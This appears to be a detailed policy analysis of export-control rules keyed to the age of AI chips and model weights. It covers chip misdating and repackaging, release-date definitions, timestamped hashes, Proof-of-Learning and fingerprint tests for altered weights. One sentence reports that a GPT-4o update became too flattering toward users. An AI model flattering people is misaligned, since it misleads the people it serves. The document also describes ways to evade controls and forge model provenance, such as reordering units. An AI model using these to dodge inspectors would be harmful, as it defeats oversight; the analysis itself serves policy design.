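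GAO's purchases show that some sellers will supply whatever date a buyer asks for, but not how common this is. GAO warned that its sample was too small and selective to support a general estimate, and it had deliberately asked for parts that could not exist.

GAO's vendors made old parts look newer, whereas a dealer using an exemption for old AI chips would want to make new ones look older. That might take similar work on the markings, but the false date would be harder to disprove. The 2006 date on the memory chip had to be false because production had ended by then. The H200 has had a longer production run, so a 2024 date on one made in 2026 would be plausible. An inspector would need the record for that particular chip to disprove it.

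Officials also couldn't rely on customer complaints to find misdated chips. A company that repairs aircraft wants to know whether its parts are as new as the seller promised, and it may pay for a laboratory test. But a data centre that buys a 2026 H200 labelled as a 2024 one has little reason to complain, because the chip works at least as well as promised. The data centre might even have asked for the false label.

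In one respect, GPUs are easier to check than the parts GAO bought, because changing the markings on a GPU doesn't change the identifier stored inside the chip.

### High bandwidth memory in simple packages

In one order, GAO asked for memory chips with a single date code but received dies of different ages, including one with a 1986 copyright mark and another labelled 1992. The mixed ages were a sign of counterfeiting there, but in AI hardware they can also result from ordinary manufacturing or from an attempt to get around a control on one component.

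The December 2024 controls on HBM left room for the second possibility. They covered HBM stacks sold separately, but generally not HBM packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function was processing. Such a package could still need a licence if it was fast enough to meet the thresholds for AI chips.

SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that companies were using this exclusion to send Samsung's HBM to China. By its account, a design-services company in Taiwan had the memory packaged with a cheap logic chip, and Chinese buyers could then remove the memory and use it in their own AI processors. SemiAnalysis cited a jump in a distributor's sales after the ban, but this evidence is circumstantial because higher sales do not show what customers did with the product.

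If the account is right, a memory stack could be packaged twice. For example, a stack made in late 2023 might go into a simple package in February 2025 and then into a Huawei processor in 2026. The stack's own record would still show 2023, and the packager's record would show February 2025. Both dates would be accurate, but neither would be the date the processor was finished.

An exemption for old memory based on the stack's production date would also benefit anyone who removes old stacks and reuses them, because that date doesn't change however many times a stack is repackaged. A rule based on the package's date would treat the 2026 processor as new.

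### Stockpiled dies and the Ascend teardowns

Huawei's Ascend processors show how much old silicon can go into new packages. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese fabricator. Since September 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Whether TSMC had made the die lawfully therefore depended partly on the date, since it could have made a Huawei die without a licence in early 2020 but not in 2023.

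Huawei responded that it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, but TSMC's order records suggested otherwise. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The teardown identified the manufacturer, but only a customer's order established roughly when the die was made.

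Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited government officials in March 2025 when he wrote that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated nearly three million. The newer Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so Huawei would have enough for about 1 million to 1.5 million processors, minus any lost in packaging.

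TechInsights later examined several samples of the 910C and found dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, Bloomberg reported in October 2025. TSMC replied that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had found a year earlier and was not newly made. If so, the processor Huawei was selling in 2025 contained silicon that TSMC had finished by the autumn of 2024.

The teardown supports TSMC's explanation but can't prove it, because a die from a later production run would look the same if TSMC had not changed the design. TSMC's production records would be much stronger evidence, although TSMC had an interest in showing that it had stopped.

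Exempting old dies would not necessarily make these processors legal to trade, since General Prohibition Ten could still apply to them. But a manufacturer could legally build a similar stock. Chip companies often store finished wafers or dies and package them when orders arrive, so a company that learned of a cutoff in advance could make extra dies beforehand and sell them in new packages for years.

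### GPUs on new boards

Parts of different ages are also combined after a chip leaves the packager. In November 2023, shortly after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's RTX 4090 to China, hardware news sites published photographs of Chinese workshops taking apart these gaming cards and moving the GPU and memory to new boards with coolers suited to servers. The GPUs could date from 2022 or 2023, while the boards were new. The reports relied mainly on photographs from Chinese forums, so they are better evidence that the practice existed than of its scale.

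Repairs have a similar effect. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, including banned ones, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. The work included replacing broken components. If that company replaced parts on every board, it would create up to 6,000 boards of mixed age a year without anyone trying to mislead an inspector.

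Such combinations are easy with Nvidia's data-centre hardware because GPUs such as the A100 come as modules that technicians mount on a baseboard. In the Gatekeeper case, BIS detained equipment that included complete baseboards, and the last shipment it describes consisted of 85 separate A100s. A technician could put eight of those modules, made in 2021, on a baseboard made in 2026. As with a repaired server, anyone reading the serial number on the outside would then infer the wrong age.

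Moving a GPU to a different board does not change its computing speed, so a performance threshold for the chip would apply in the same way before and after the move. Under a production-date rule, the result depends on whether the rule uses the GPU's production date or the board's.

### Which part sets the date

Suppose a packager assembles a processor in March 2026 from a die made in 2023 and memory made in 2024. A rule could date the processor by its oldest part (2023), its newest part (2024) or its final assembly (2026). With a cutoff of January 1, 2025, the processor would count as new only if the rule used its final assembly date.

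The table applies the same cutoff to other cases, on the assumption that every listed part counts, "final assembly" means packaging the chip, and products from before the cutoff get looser treatment.

| Product | Oldest part | Newest part | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 die and 2024 memory, packaged in 2026 | Looser | Looser | Stricter |
| 2023 die and 2026 memory, packaged in 2026 | Looser | Stricter | Stricter |
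| 2026 die and 2024 memory, packaged in 2026 | Looser | Stricter | Stricter |
| GPU made and packaged in 2024, on a 2026 board | Looser | Stricter | Looser |

Dating a product by its oldest part would exempt the most products and be the easiest rule to exploit. A manufacturer could use a single old memory stack to exempt a package with a new processor, as in the third row. A government could prevent this by dating the product by its processor die alone, but companies could still stockpile dies. Based on the estimates for Huawei, such an exemption could cover more than a million processors that did not yet exist on the cutoff date.

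Dating hardware by its newest part would stop manufacturers from using one old component to exempt a new chip. It would still exempt a package made entirely from old stock, so companies would have a reason to store memory as well as dies. It would also penalize repairs. If a technician replaced one of eight GPUs in a 2024 server with a 2026 model, the whole server would count as new, and its owner would have a reason to hide the repair or leave the broken GPU in place. The rule would need an exception for repairs, and sellers might then describe larger changes as repairs.

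Dating chips from final assembly would remove the benefit of storing dies to package later. Companies would instead rush to package them before the cutoff. They could also package dies in a cheap or unfinished form to get an early date, then redo or finish the packaging later, much as SemiAnalysis describes with HBM. A rule could treat any package that is opened and reassembled as new, but inspectors would have to detect the later work, which the original packager's records would not show.

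American truck regulation offers a close comparison. Manufacturers sold "gliders", new truck bodies and frames that they or their customers fitted with rebuilt older engines. The engines generally had to meet only the emission standards of their original year. The Environmental Protection Agency found that annual glider sales rose from a few hundred in the mid-2000s to thousands a decade later, as standards for new engines became stricter. In 2016 it adopted a rule generally requiring the engine to meet the standards for the year the glider was assembled, with limited exemptions for small manufacturers.

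The agency switched its test from the age of a part to the date of assembly after companies had built a business around old parts. The comparison with chips isn't exact, because engines wear out and need rebuilding, while a die can be stored for years without losing speed. Dies are therefore easier to stockpile than engines, although they lose value as faster chips appear.

For AI chips, the date of final packaging seems the best of the three. Each GPU has only one such date, which does not change when someone moves the GPU to another board, and using it stops companies from extending the exemption by stockpiling dies. In a server with seven GPUs from 2024 and one from 2026, only the 2026 GPU would count as new, so the owner could report a repair without losing the exemption for the rest.

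The packaging date is harder to establish for chips from an uncooperative company. The parts inside an Ascend processor, identified by a teardown, give only an earliest possible date. Huawei's packager could have assembled them a week later or two years later. That uncertainty would count against an exemption if the owner had to prove the date. If the government had to prove it, the owner of a processor packaged in 2026 could point to its 2023 die and claim that the package was just as old.

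## What counts as a model's release and how its date is proved

AI models have no equivalent of a chip's packaging date, so a rule keyed to a model's release date has to name the event that counts as release, and someone has to prove when it happened. The United States briefly had an export control on model weights that used computing power instead of a release date. Since August 2025, the European Union has had a rule that depends on a model's release date, but it is not an export control.

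### The American control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), it would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Sending covered weights to any country required a licence, but companies from the United States and 18 allied places were exempt if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences to other companies.

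The rule's technical notes show how to count the operations for a simple network:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data points

For each data point, training takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which is used to adjust the weights. Developers use the same estimate for large language models, counting the data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

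A developer could not get under the threshold simply by training a small model on a large model's output. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished text generated by a single closed model, the developer had to add to its count the operations used to train the closed model and to generate the text. Suppose a small model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, mostly on such text from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10^25. The small model would count as at least 1.1 × 10^26 and need a licence.

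BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. The threshold exempted nearly all existing models without using a cutoff date. It would also have exempted a small model trained in 2027, which a rule based on a cutoff date would have covered.

The rule's savings clause was written for goods. It protected shipments aboard a carrier on May 15, 2025, a condition that is hard to apply to a file sent over the internet in a few hours.

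That file doesn't pass through customs either, so BIS asked cloud companies to do some of the checking. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, warns cloud companies that help train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied places to ask whether the customer plans to export the weights. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on American-controlled chips. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn doubted that this would work because it was unclear whether foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to it.

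BIS never had to settle this question, because it announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule then removed 4E091, the provision on foreign-trained models, and the exception for allied companies.

The law firms' accounts of the November rule don't suggest that BIS replaced 4E091 with another control on weights. Like most American technology, unpublished American weights can still need a licence for an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, but this depends on the recipient, not the model's age. The November rule also affects models indirectly. Holland & Knight note that its limit on computing for Chinese companies can cover a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, though the licence is still for the chips. China's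 own list of technologies that need permission to leave the country has included personalised recommendation technology since 2020, and that entry doesn't use a release date either.

### How the threshold moved with open models

Under 4E091, a closed model could become exempt from the control because another company published a better one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was available to download. The rule therefore exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model with the most efficient published methods. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes this threshold as a scale that floats upwards.

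Suppose a developer finished a closed model in March with 2 × 10^26 operations, when the best published model could be matched with 5 × 10^25. The closed model needed a licence. In June another company published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, and the closed model became exempt. By December, researchers had found a way to match the published model with only 10^26. The closed model stayed exempt, because the rule did not let the published model's figure fall as methods improved.

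This was the closest that American rules came to a "sliding scale" for AI models. The limit moved with the best published model, so no one had to prove when a closed model was released. Officials needed to know only which published model was best and how much computing it would take to match it. An exporter could make that judgement itself or ask BIS, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

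The rule's preamble and its binding text described different exemptions. The preamble exempted models "less powerful" than the best open one, while the binding text compared training operations. A developer with secret, unusually efficient methods could train a better model than any open one with fewer operations than the limit, so the binding text would exempt a model that the preamble would not. This case was realistic, since the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that closed developers' private methods got more capability out of the same computing power.

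### Why publication takes weights outside the rules

Published technology and software are generally not "subject to the EAR". Under section 734.7, they count as published once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. Posting them on an open website is enough. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can send them to China without a licence. Publication would have exempted even a model above the 4E091 threshold.

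With 4E091, BIS was trying to protect the weights that developers kept secret, and publishing one company's model did not release a stronger one belonging to another. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far when it argues that this exclusion, with others, made 4E091 largely symbolic because every open-weight model was automatically excluded. It is also not always obvious whether weights have been published. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, under terms that barred them from sharing it. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. A release-date rule would need to settle whether such a leak counts as a release, since the public had the model in practice even though Meta had not published it.

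The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also change the exclusion. It already controls some encryption software and certain files for making gun parts even when they are published. In January 2025, BIS said that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep watching them.

Changing the rule would do little about weights that are already published. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some uploaded them again. A government can't recall such copies from computers around the world, so for open weights a cutoff date is useful only if it restricts models that developers have not yet published.

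### The European Union's date line

The EU's AI Act regulates which AI products companies may put on the European market, wherever the companies are based. Since August 2, 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For models placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025, Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply.

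The line matters most in the second of those two years, because the European Commission's power to fine these providers began only in August 2026. In December 2026, for example, the Commission could fine the provider of a model from September 2025 for missing documentation, but not the provider of one from July 2025. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would have postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the duties for high-risk systems, but kept the 2027 date for older models.

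"Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A launch elsewhere does not count. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. A model launched in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that October would be new under the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through a programming interface, posting it for download and building it into a chatbot or mobile app.

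Under the same guidelines, the Commission treats everything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, so an update keeps the original date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, three days after the cutoff. Opus 4.1 has until 2027 to comply if it came from the same pre-training run as Opus 4, but the duties applied at once if Anthropic started again from scratch. A regulator would need the training records to determine which happened, because the names and launch dates aren't enough.

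The Commission suggests treating a company that changes another company's model as the provider of a new model if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the Act's threshold for that type of model. Its duties as the new provider are limited to the changes it made.

4E091 had a similar test for closed models derived from published ones, but with a different limit. A derived model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the moving threshold. (The preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since the binding text's figure is exactly a quarter of 10^26.) If a company spent 2.2 × 10^25 operations retraining the Llama model described earlier, that would be 58 percent of the original computing. The result would be a new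 model in the EU, but 4E091 would still have counted it as a version of a published one.

Neither test can be applied by looking at the finished weights, because they don't record how much computing went into them. A company that wants an altered model to keep its old date also has a reason to underreport the amount.

### Rival meanings of release

GPT-4's release date depends on which event counts as its release. OpenAI announced the model in March 2023, but some people had unknowingly been using an early version for five weeks in the limited preview of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The table applies two possible cutoffs to GPT-4.

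| Event | Date for GPT-4 | Old with a cutoff of March 1, 2023? | Old with a cutoff of April 1, 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview, inside Bing | February 7, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement and access for paying ChatGPT users | March 14, 2023 | No | Yes |
| Programming interface open to paying developers generally | July 6, 2023 | No | No |
| Published weights | Never | No | No |

An announcement's date is the easiest to prove, but a rule based on announcements would also be the easiest to abuse, because a company could describe future models before the cutoff and build them afterwards. OpenAI announced its video model Sora in February 2024 but did not offer it to the public until December, when it launched a newer, faster version.

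Limited previews are harder to date because testers may have signed confidentiality agreements or, as with Bing, may not know which model they are using. A rule that counted previews as releases would also need a minimum number of outside users. Otherwise a developer could set a release date by briefly giving one friendly customer access.

Opening a model to paying customers leaves much better evidence, since thousands of people can confirm the date. But they see only the model's answers, so they can't confirm that the developer is still running the same weights. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without changing its name. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The model called GPT-4o on April 26 was therefore not the one OpenAI had released under that name in May 2024. OpenAI also offers developers fixed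 versions with dates in their names, which helps, but only the company can check that the weights behind each name haven't changed.

A release is easiest to identify when the weights are published, because outsiders can download the file and see exactly what the developer released. For closed models, the best release date is probably the day ordinary customers could first buy access to one identified version of the weights. A rule that ties the date only to a model's name, or to a pre-training run as in the EU, encourages companies to launch a rough early version before the cutoff and improve it for years. Tying the date to a specific version is stricter, but it makes every small repair a new model. Exempting security fixes would reduce that problem, although regulators would then have to judge what counts as a fix.

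### Proving that a model existed by a certain date

A hash can identify a version of a model without revealing its weights. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a different number, and no known method can construct another file with the same hash. The Llama model's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so a computer that processes one gigabyte a second could hash them in about 14 minutes.

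The hash has no date of its own, so the developer needs an outsider to record when it received it. With a trusted timestamp, this works as follows:

1. The developer computes the hash and sends it to a timestamping company. The weights stay on the developer's servers.
2. The company adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.
3. Years later, an inspector hashes the weights again, compares the two hashes and checks the signature.

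If the hashes match, the file existed when the company signed. But a dishonest timestamping company, or someone who stole its signing key, could sign a false time. Haber and Stornetta addressed this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) by linking each timestamp to earlier ones, so that inserting a false entry later would break the chain. A company they founded later printed a summary hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week, so records with a backdated entry would no longer match the hashes in old newspapers.

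Public online logs now do the same job. A log's operator combines all the entries into one summary hash, which outsiders save. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a billion by supplying only about 30 other hashes, because each one halves the part of the log left to account for. If the operator later alters an old entry, the summary hash no longer matches the saved copies.

Such a record proves that the file existed by a certain date, but the file could be older, since a developer can wait years before lodging a hash. The record also does not prove that anyone outside the company could use the model. If OpenAI had lodged GPT-4's hash when training ended in August 2022, the record would have proved that the weights existed seven months before the launch, but not when the launch took place. To prove release, the developer also needs evidence of access, such as customer invoices,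 independent tests or an archived download page that lists the hash.

For a closed model, an inspector also has to confirm that the servers are running the file with that hash. This requires access to the developer's machines or a signed report from the hardware, similar to the attestation used for GPUs.

### Proving that a model was made after a certain date

To show that something is new, its maker has to include information that nobody could have had earlier. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. The maker of a computer file can include a random number from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a new 512-bit one every minute. A file that contains the number from noon on June 3, 2026 cannot be older than that.

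Adding the number to a weights file would prove very little, because a developer could add it to weights from 2023. The number has to affect the training itself. A developer could use it to generate the random starting weights and to set the order of the training data. The finished weights would then depend on a number that did not exist before June 3.

An inspector could not see this in the finished weights and would have to check the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save intermediate copies of the weights so that a checker can repeat selected stretches of training and compare the results. If a developer had secretly swapped in an old model near the start, the weights would jump in a way that ordinary training could not reproduce. But chips do not repeat large calculations exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, which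 a forger can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by some of the same researchers, describes ways to fool the method. The idea is promising, but regulators could not yet rely on it against a determined cheat.

An easier test is to question the model about recent events. An inspector could ask a model without internet access about 20 unpredictable events from March 2026, each with two equally likely outcomes. An older model would get all 20 right by luck about once in a million attempts (2^20 is 1,048,576), so a perfect score is strong evidence that someone trained this version after those events. It doesn't show that the whole model is new, since a developer can add recent facts to a 2023 model with a short round of extra training. A poor score is even weaker evidence of the model's age, because developers often train new models on data that ends many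 months before release.

### Which proof each rule needs

Suppose a government exempts models released before January 1, 2025 from its export controls. An honest developer can give good evidence that its model qualifies by providing a timestamped hash of the weights and evidence of access. A developer trying to pass off a 2026 model as older would need a 2024 timestamp on a hash of that model's weights, which is practically impossible to produce afterwards. Registering thousands of hashes in advance would not help, because the developer can't compute the hash of a model it hasn't trained yet.

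Now suppose the government instead exempts new models from the controls, perhaps because it began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2025 and distrusts earlier ones. A timestamp can't prove that a model is new, since a developer could timestamp an old model's hash today. The developer needs proof that it trained the model after the cutoff, and it has to plan for this before training begins.

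| What the rule frees | What the developer must show | Best proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released before the cutoff | People could use this model by then | Timestamped hash and evidence of access | Later updates have different hashes |
| Models trained after the cutoff | Training could not have started earlier | A later random number used in training, with records to check | Hard to verify, and impossible to add afterwards |
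| Models first released after the cutoff, whenever trained | Nobody released the model earlier | Search for earlier access | A secret preview may leave no public trace |

The last row is difficult because the developer has to prove that it did not release the model earlier. If it trained the model after the cutoff, the random number proves that the release also came after the cutoff, since nobody can release a model before training it. If it trained the model in 2024 and held it back until 2025, nothing in the file can show that the developer didn't give a customer early access.

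The EU's rule exempts older models, at least until August 2027, and a timestamp can help show that a model is old enough. But the EU treats later updates as part of the same model, and a hash from July 2025 will not match weights updated in 2026. A provider could address this by filing hashes of intermediate copies throughout development, with records of how it produced each copy from the last. The hashes would establish the dates, but a regulator would still have to check the records to confirm that the copies belong to one pre-training run. A rule that covers copies altered by other people has the same problem, and the regulator would not have the developer's records to rely on.

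### Repository histories and signatures

Developers usually publish weights in online repositories whose recorded histories can be altered. Most of these repositories use Git, software that records a date for every change. The date comes from the computer of the person making the change, who can set it to anything. The repository's owner can also replace the whole history with a new one. Hugging Face, the main site for open models, offers a command that merges all of a repository's past changes into one.

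Copies held by other people are much harder to falsify. Each Git entry includes a hash that depends on its contents and on the previous entry, so rewriting an old entry changes all the later hashes. If a university copied the repository in 2024, its copy will not match a history that the owner rewrote in 2026. Large weights files are usually stored outside the main Git history, which holds only a small text file with each one's SHA-256 hash and size. An archived copy of that text file with a reliable date is enough to identify the weights, so the university need not have stored hundreds of gigabytes.

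The hosting site's own records are better evidence than Git's dates because the repository's owner does not control them, but they can still mislead. Hugging Face began storing creation dates only in March 2022, and it shows March 2, 2022 for every older repository, including those for models that Google released in 2018. A creation date is also for the repository, not the files in it. A developer could create an empty repository in 2024, keep it private and add new weights in 2026. The useful record is when the site received the particular file and made it public.

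Some developers also sign their models. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that lists the hashes of all a model's files and signs the list. Anyone can then check who signed the model and whether the files have changed since. The signature alone doesn't prove when the model was signed, because a signer can set the computer's clock back. But the tool can also use Sigstore, a service that gives the signer a certificate valid for about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log, where the entry serves as a timestamp for the files.

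Even so, the log records the date of signing. If Meta first signed its 2024 Llama weights in December 2026, the log would show December 2026, and an inspector who took that as the release date would treat an old model as new.

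## Relabelled weights

A timestamped hash identifies one exact file, but developers rarely leave weights unchanged. They usually have ordinary reasons for training weights further, compressing them or blending them with others. Someone could use the same techniques to pass off a 2026 model as one from 2024, or another company's model as their own. Researchers have built tests that recognise altered weights, and some are very accurate. These tests can show that two models are related, but they provide much less evidence of when either model was made.

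### How people rename and alter weights

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, soon explained that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by a customer's employee. Mistral had made that model by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and Mensch said this training ended in September 2023.

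Comparing hashes can identify a weights file that has only been renamed, because the file's name is not part of the contents that are hashed. But a weights file usually starts with a header that lists the name, number format and shape of each block of weights. Editing one of those names changes the hash even though every weight stays the same.

Other methods change the weights themselves:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, which shifts many of its weights slightly.
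- Merging averages the weights of two or more models. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in another, an equal blend has 0.25. No training is necessary.
- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. It can shrink a 15-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes by rounding the numbers.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has generated. The student copies none of the teacher's weights.

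Someone who only wants to defeat a comparison of weights can also reorder the units inside a layer. Suppose a layer has two units. The first multiplies its input by 2 and its output by 3, and the second multiplies them by 5 and 1. For an input of 1, the layer returns 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. After the units are swapped, it returns 5 × 1 + 2 × 3, which is also 11. The model behaves as before, but its weights are in different places.

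| Alteration | Does the old hash match? | Trace of the source in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| New file name | Yes | Complete |
| Edited header | No | Complete |
| Reordered units | No | Complete, but in another order |
| Quantization | No | Strong |
| Fine-tuning | No | Usually strong |
| Merging | No | Strong for each parent |
| Distillation | No | None from the teacher |

An honest seller of a quantized model can overcome the hash problem by naming the original model and the conversion program. An inspector who repeats the conversion with the same settings will often get an identical file. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, so the inspector needs a test that tolerates differences.

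### Testing whether two models share a starting point

Training starts from random weights. If two developers start separately, unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other, even if both train on the same text. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 normally stays where it was. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

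1. In one layer, compare every unit of the first model with every unit of the second.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order.
4. Calculate the chance of such a result if the models were independent (the p-value).
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Step 3 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

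Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of the two units in a pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, each d is zero and r is 1. A random pairing gives an r near zero. Combining the layers makes the test powerful. Even if each of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight Llama design. These models form 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. All the related pairs had extremely small p-values. Llama 2 and its descendant CodeLlama, for example, had a p-value below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision. Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, had a p-value of 0.60. The test also linked the leaked Mistral model to Llama 2.

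To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights. The p-values were spread widely, as they should be for independent models, but one was 0.027. An inspector who used the common 5 percent threshold would have wrongly called the models related. Since p-values for related models were usually below 10^-60, the inspector could set a much stricter threshold and still miss few related models.

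Reordering the units defeats this test. The researchers therefore designed a second test for layers in which two sets of weights process the same input and the model multiplies the results unit by unit. Anyone who reorders one set must reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The second test pairs the units twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two pairings match. It still detected a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing layers with a newly trained one. Its results are not guaranteed to be true p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

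When two models are related, neither version can show which is the parent, or whether they are siblings with the same parent. Both also classify a distilled student as independent of its teacher, unless the student started from the teacher's weights. The second test linked GPT-2 to DistilGPT2, which started from GPT-2's weights.

### Fingerprints from weights and activations

A fingerprint reduces each model to a set of measurements and scores how similar two sets are. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, observed that later training barely changes the overall direction of a model's weights. One of their two measures, PCS, treats all the weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between two models:

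similarity = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

In this formula, a and b are the weights at the same position in each model. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Reordering the units makes this comparison unreliable, so the second measure, ICS, multiplies certain blocks of weights together so that many reorderings cancel out.

Heavy retraining can still defeat both measures. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with its descendants and found that ICS fell to 0.50 after 13 billion tokens of further training and to 0.23 after 700 billion, in the mathematics model Llemma. The independence test recognised Llemma easily because it checks only whether the resemblance is greater than chance would produce, and a weak resemblance across thousands of units can be overwhelming evidence of that.

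REEF compares activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. It gives both models the same 200 questions and records the activations at one layer. For each model it then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions, and calculates how well the two tables agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two models' activations, and HSIC measures how closely the patterns in their tables correspond. Reordering the units does not affect the score, and the models can have different sizes. In the original experiments, Llama 2's descendants averaged 0.997 at the chosen layer and unrelated models averaged 0.222. Llemma scored 0.996. The method still worked after the researchers removed up to 90 percent of a model's weights.

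Later results were much worse. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 56 models from seven families, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
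| REEF | Activations at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF flagged all 672 pairs of unrelated models as related. Tang and colleagues found two reasons for its high scores, the first of which is a statistical bias. With 200 questions and 8,192 activations for each, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after a correction. The second reason is that models trained on similar text organise it in similar ways. Even after the correction, seven unrelated models averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same designs with random weights. One small Qwen model was closer to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

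REEF may still help an inspector draw up a shortlist. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to rank possible sources, the right one came first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. But an inspector shouldn't treat a score above 0.5 as proof of descent.

TrFP, the new method from Tang and colleagues, measures how much each layer changes the model's internal state, relative to the size of that state, and then compares the pattern across layers. Its perfect score comes from its own designers' tests, on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports perfect results for a weight-based method, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. No errors in 90 unrelated pairs is still compatible with a false-match rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, comparing one restricted model with a million unrelated ones would produce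 about 30,000 false matches.

### Merges, compressed copies and deliberate evasion

An inspector may not need to download a whole model to compare it with others. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model, always from the same positions, and compares this sample with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on published models, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons.

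The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Each weight in a simple merge is a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the tool can find the proportions that best reproduce the sample. For the model Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Its result on whether the model was a merge at all was less conclusive, because two of the parents were very similar. The method also needs a list of candidate parents. If the true parent is missing from the list, the tool may assign a large share to a grandparent.

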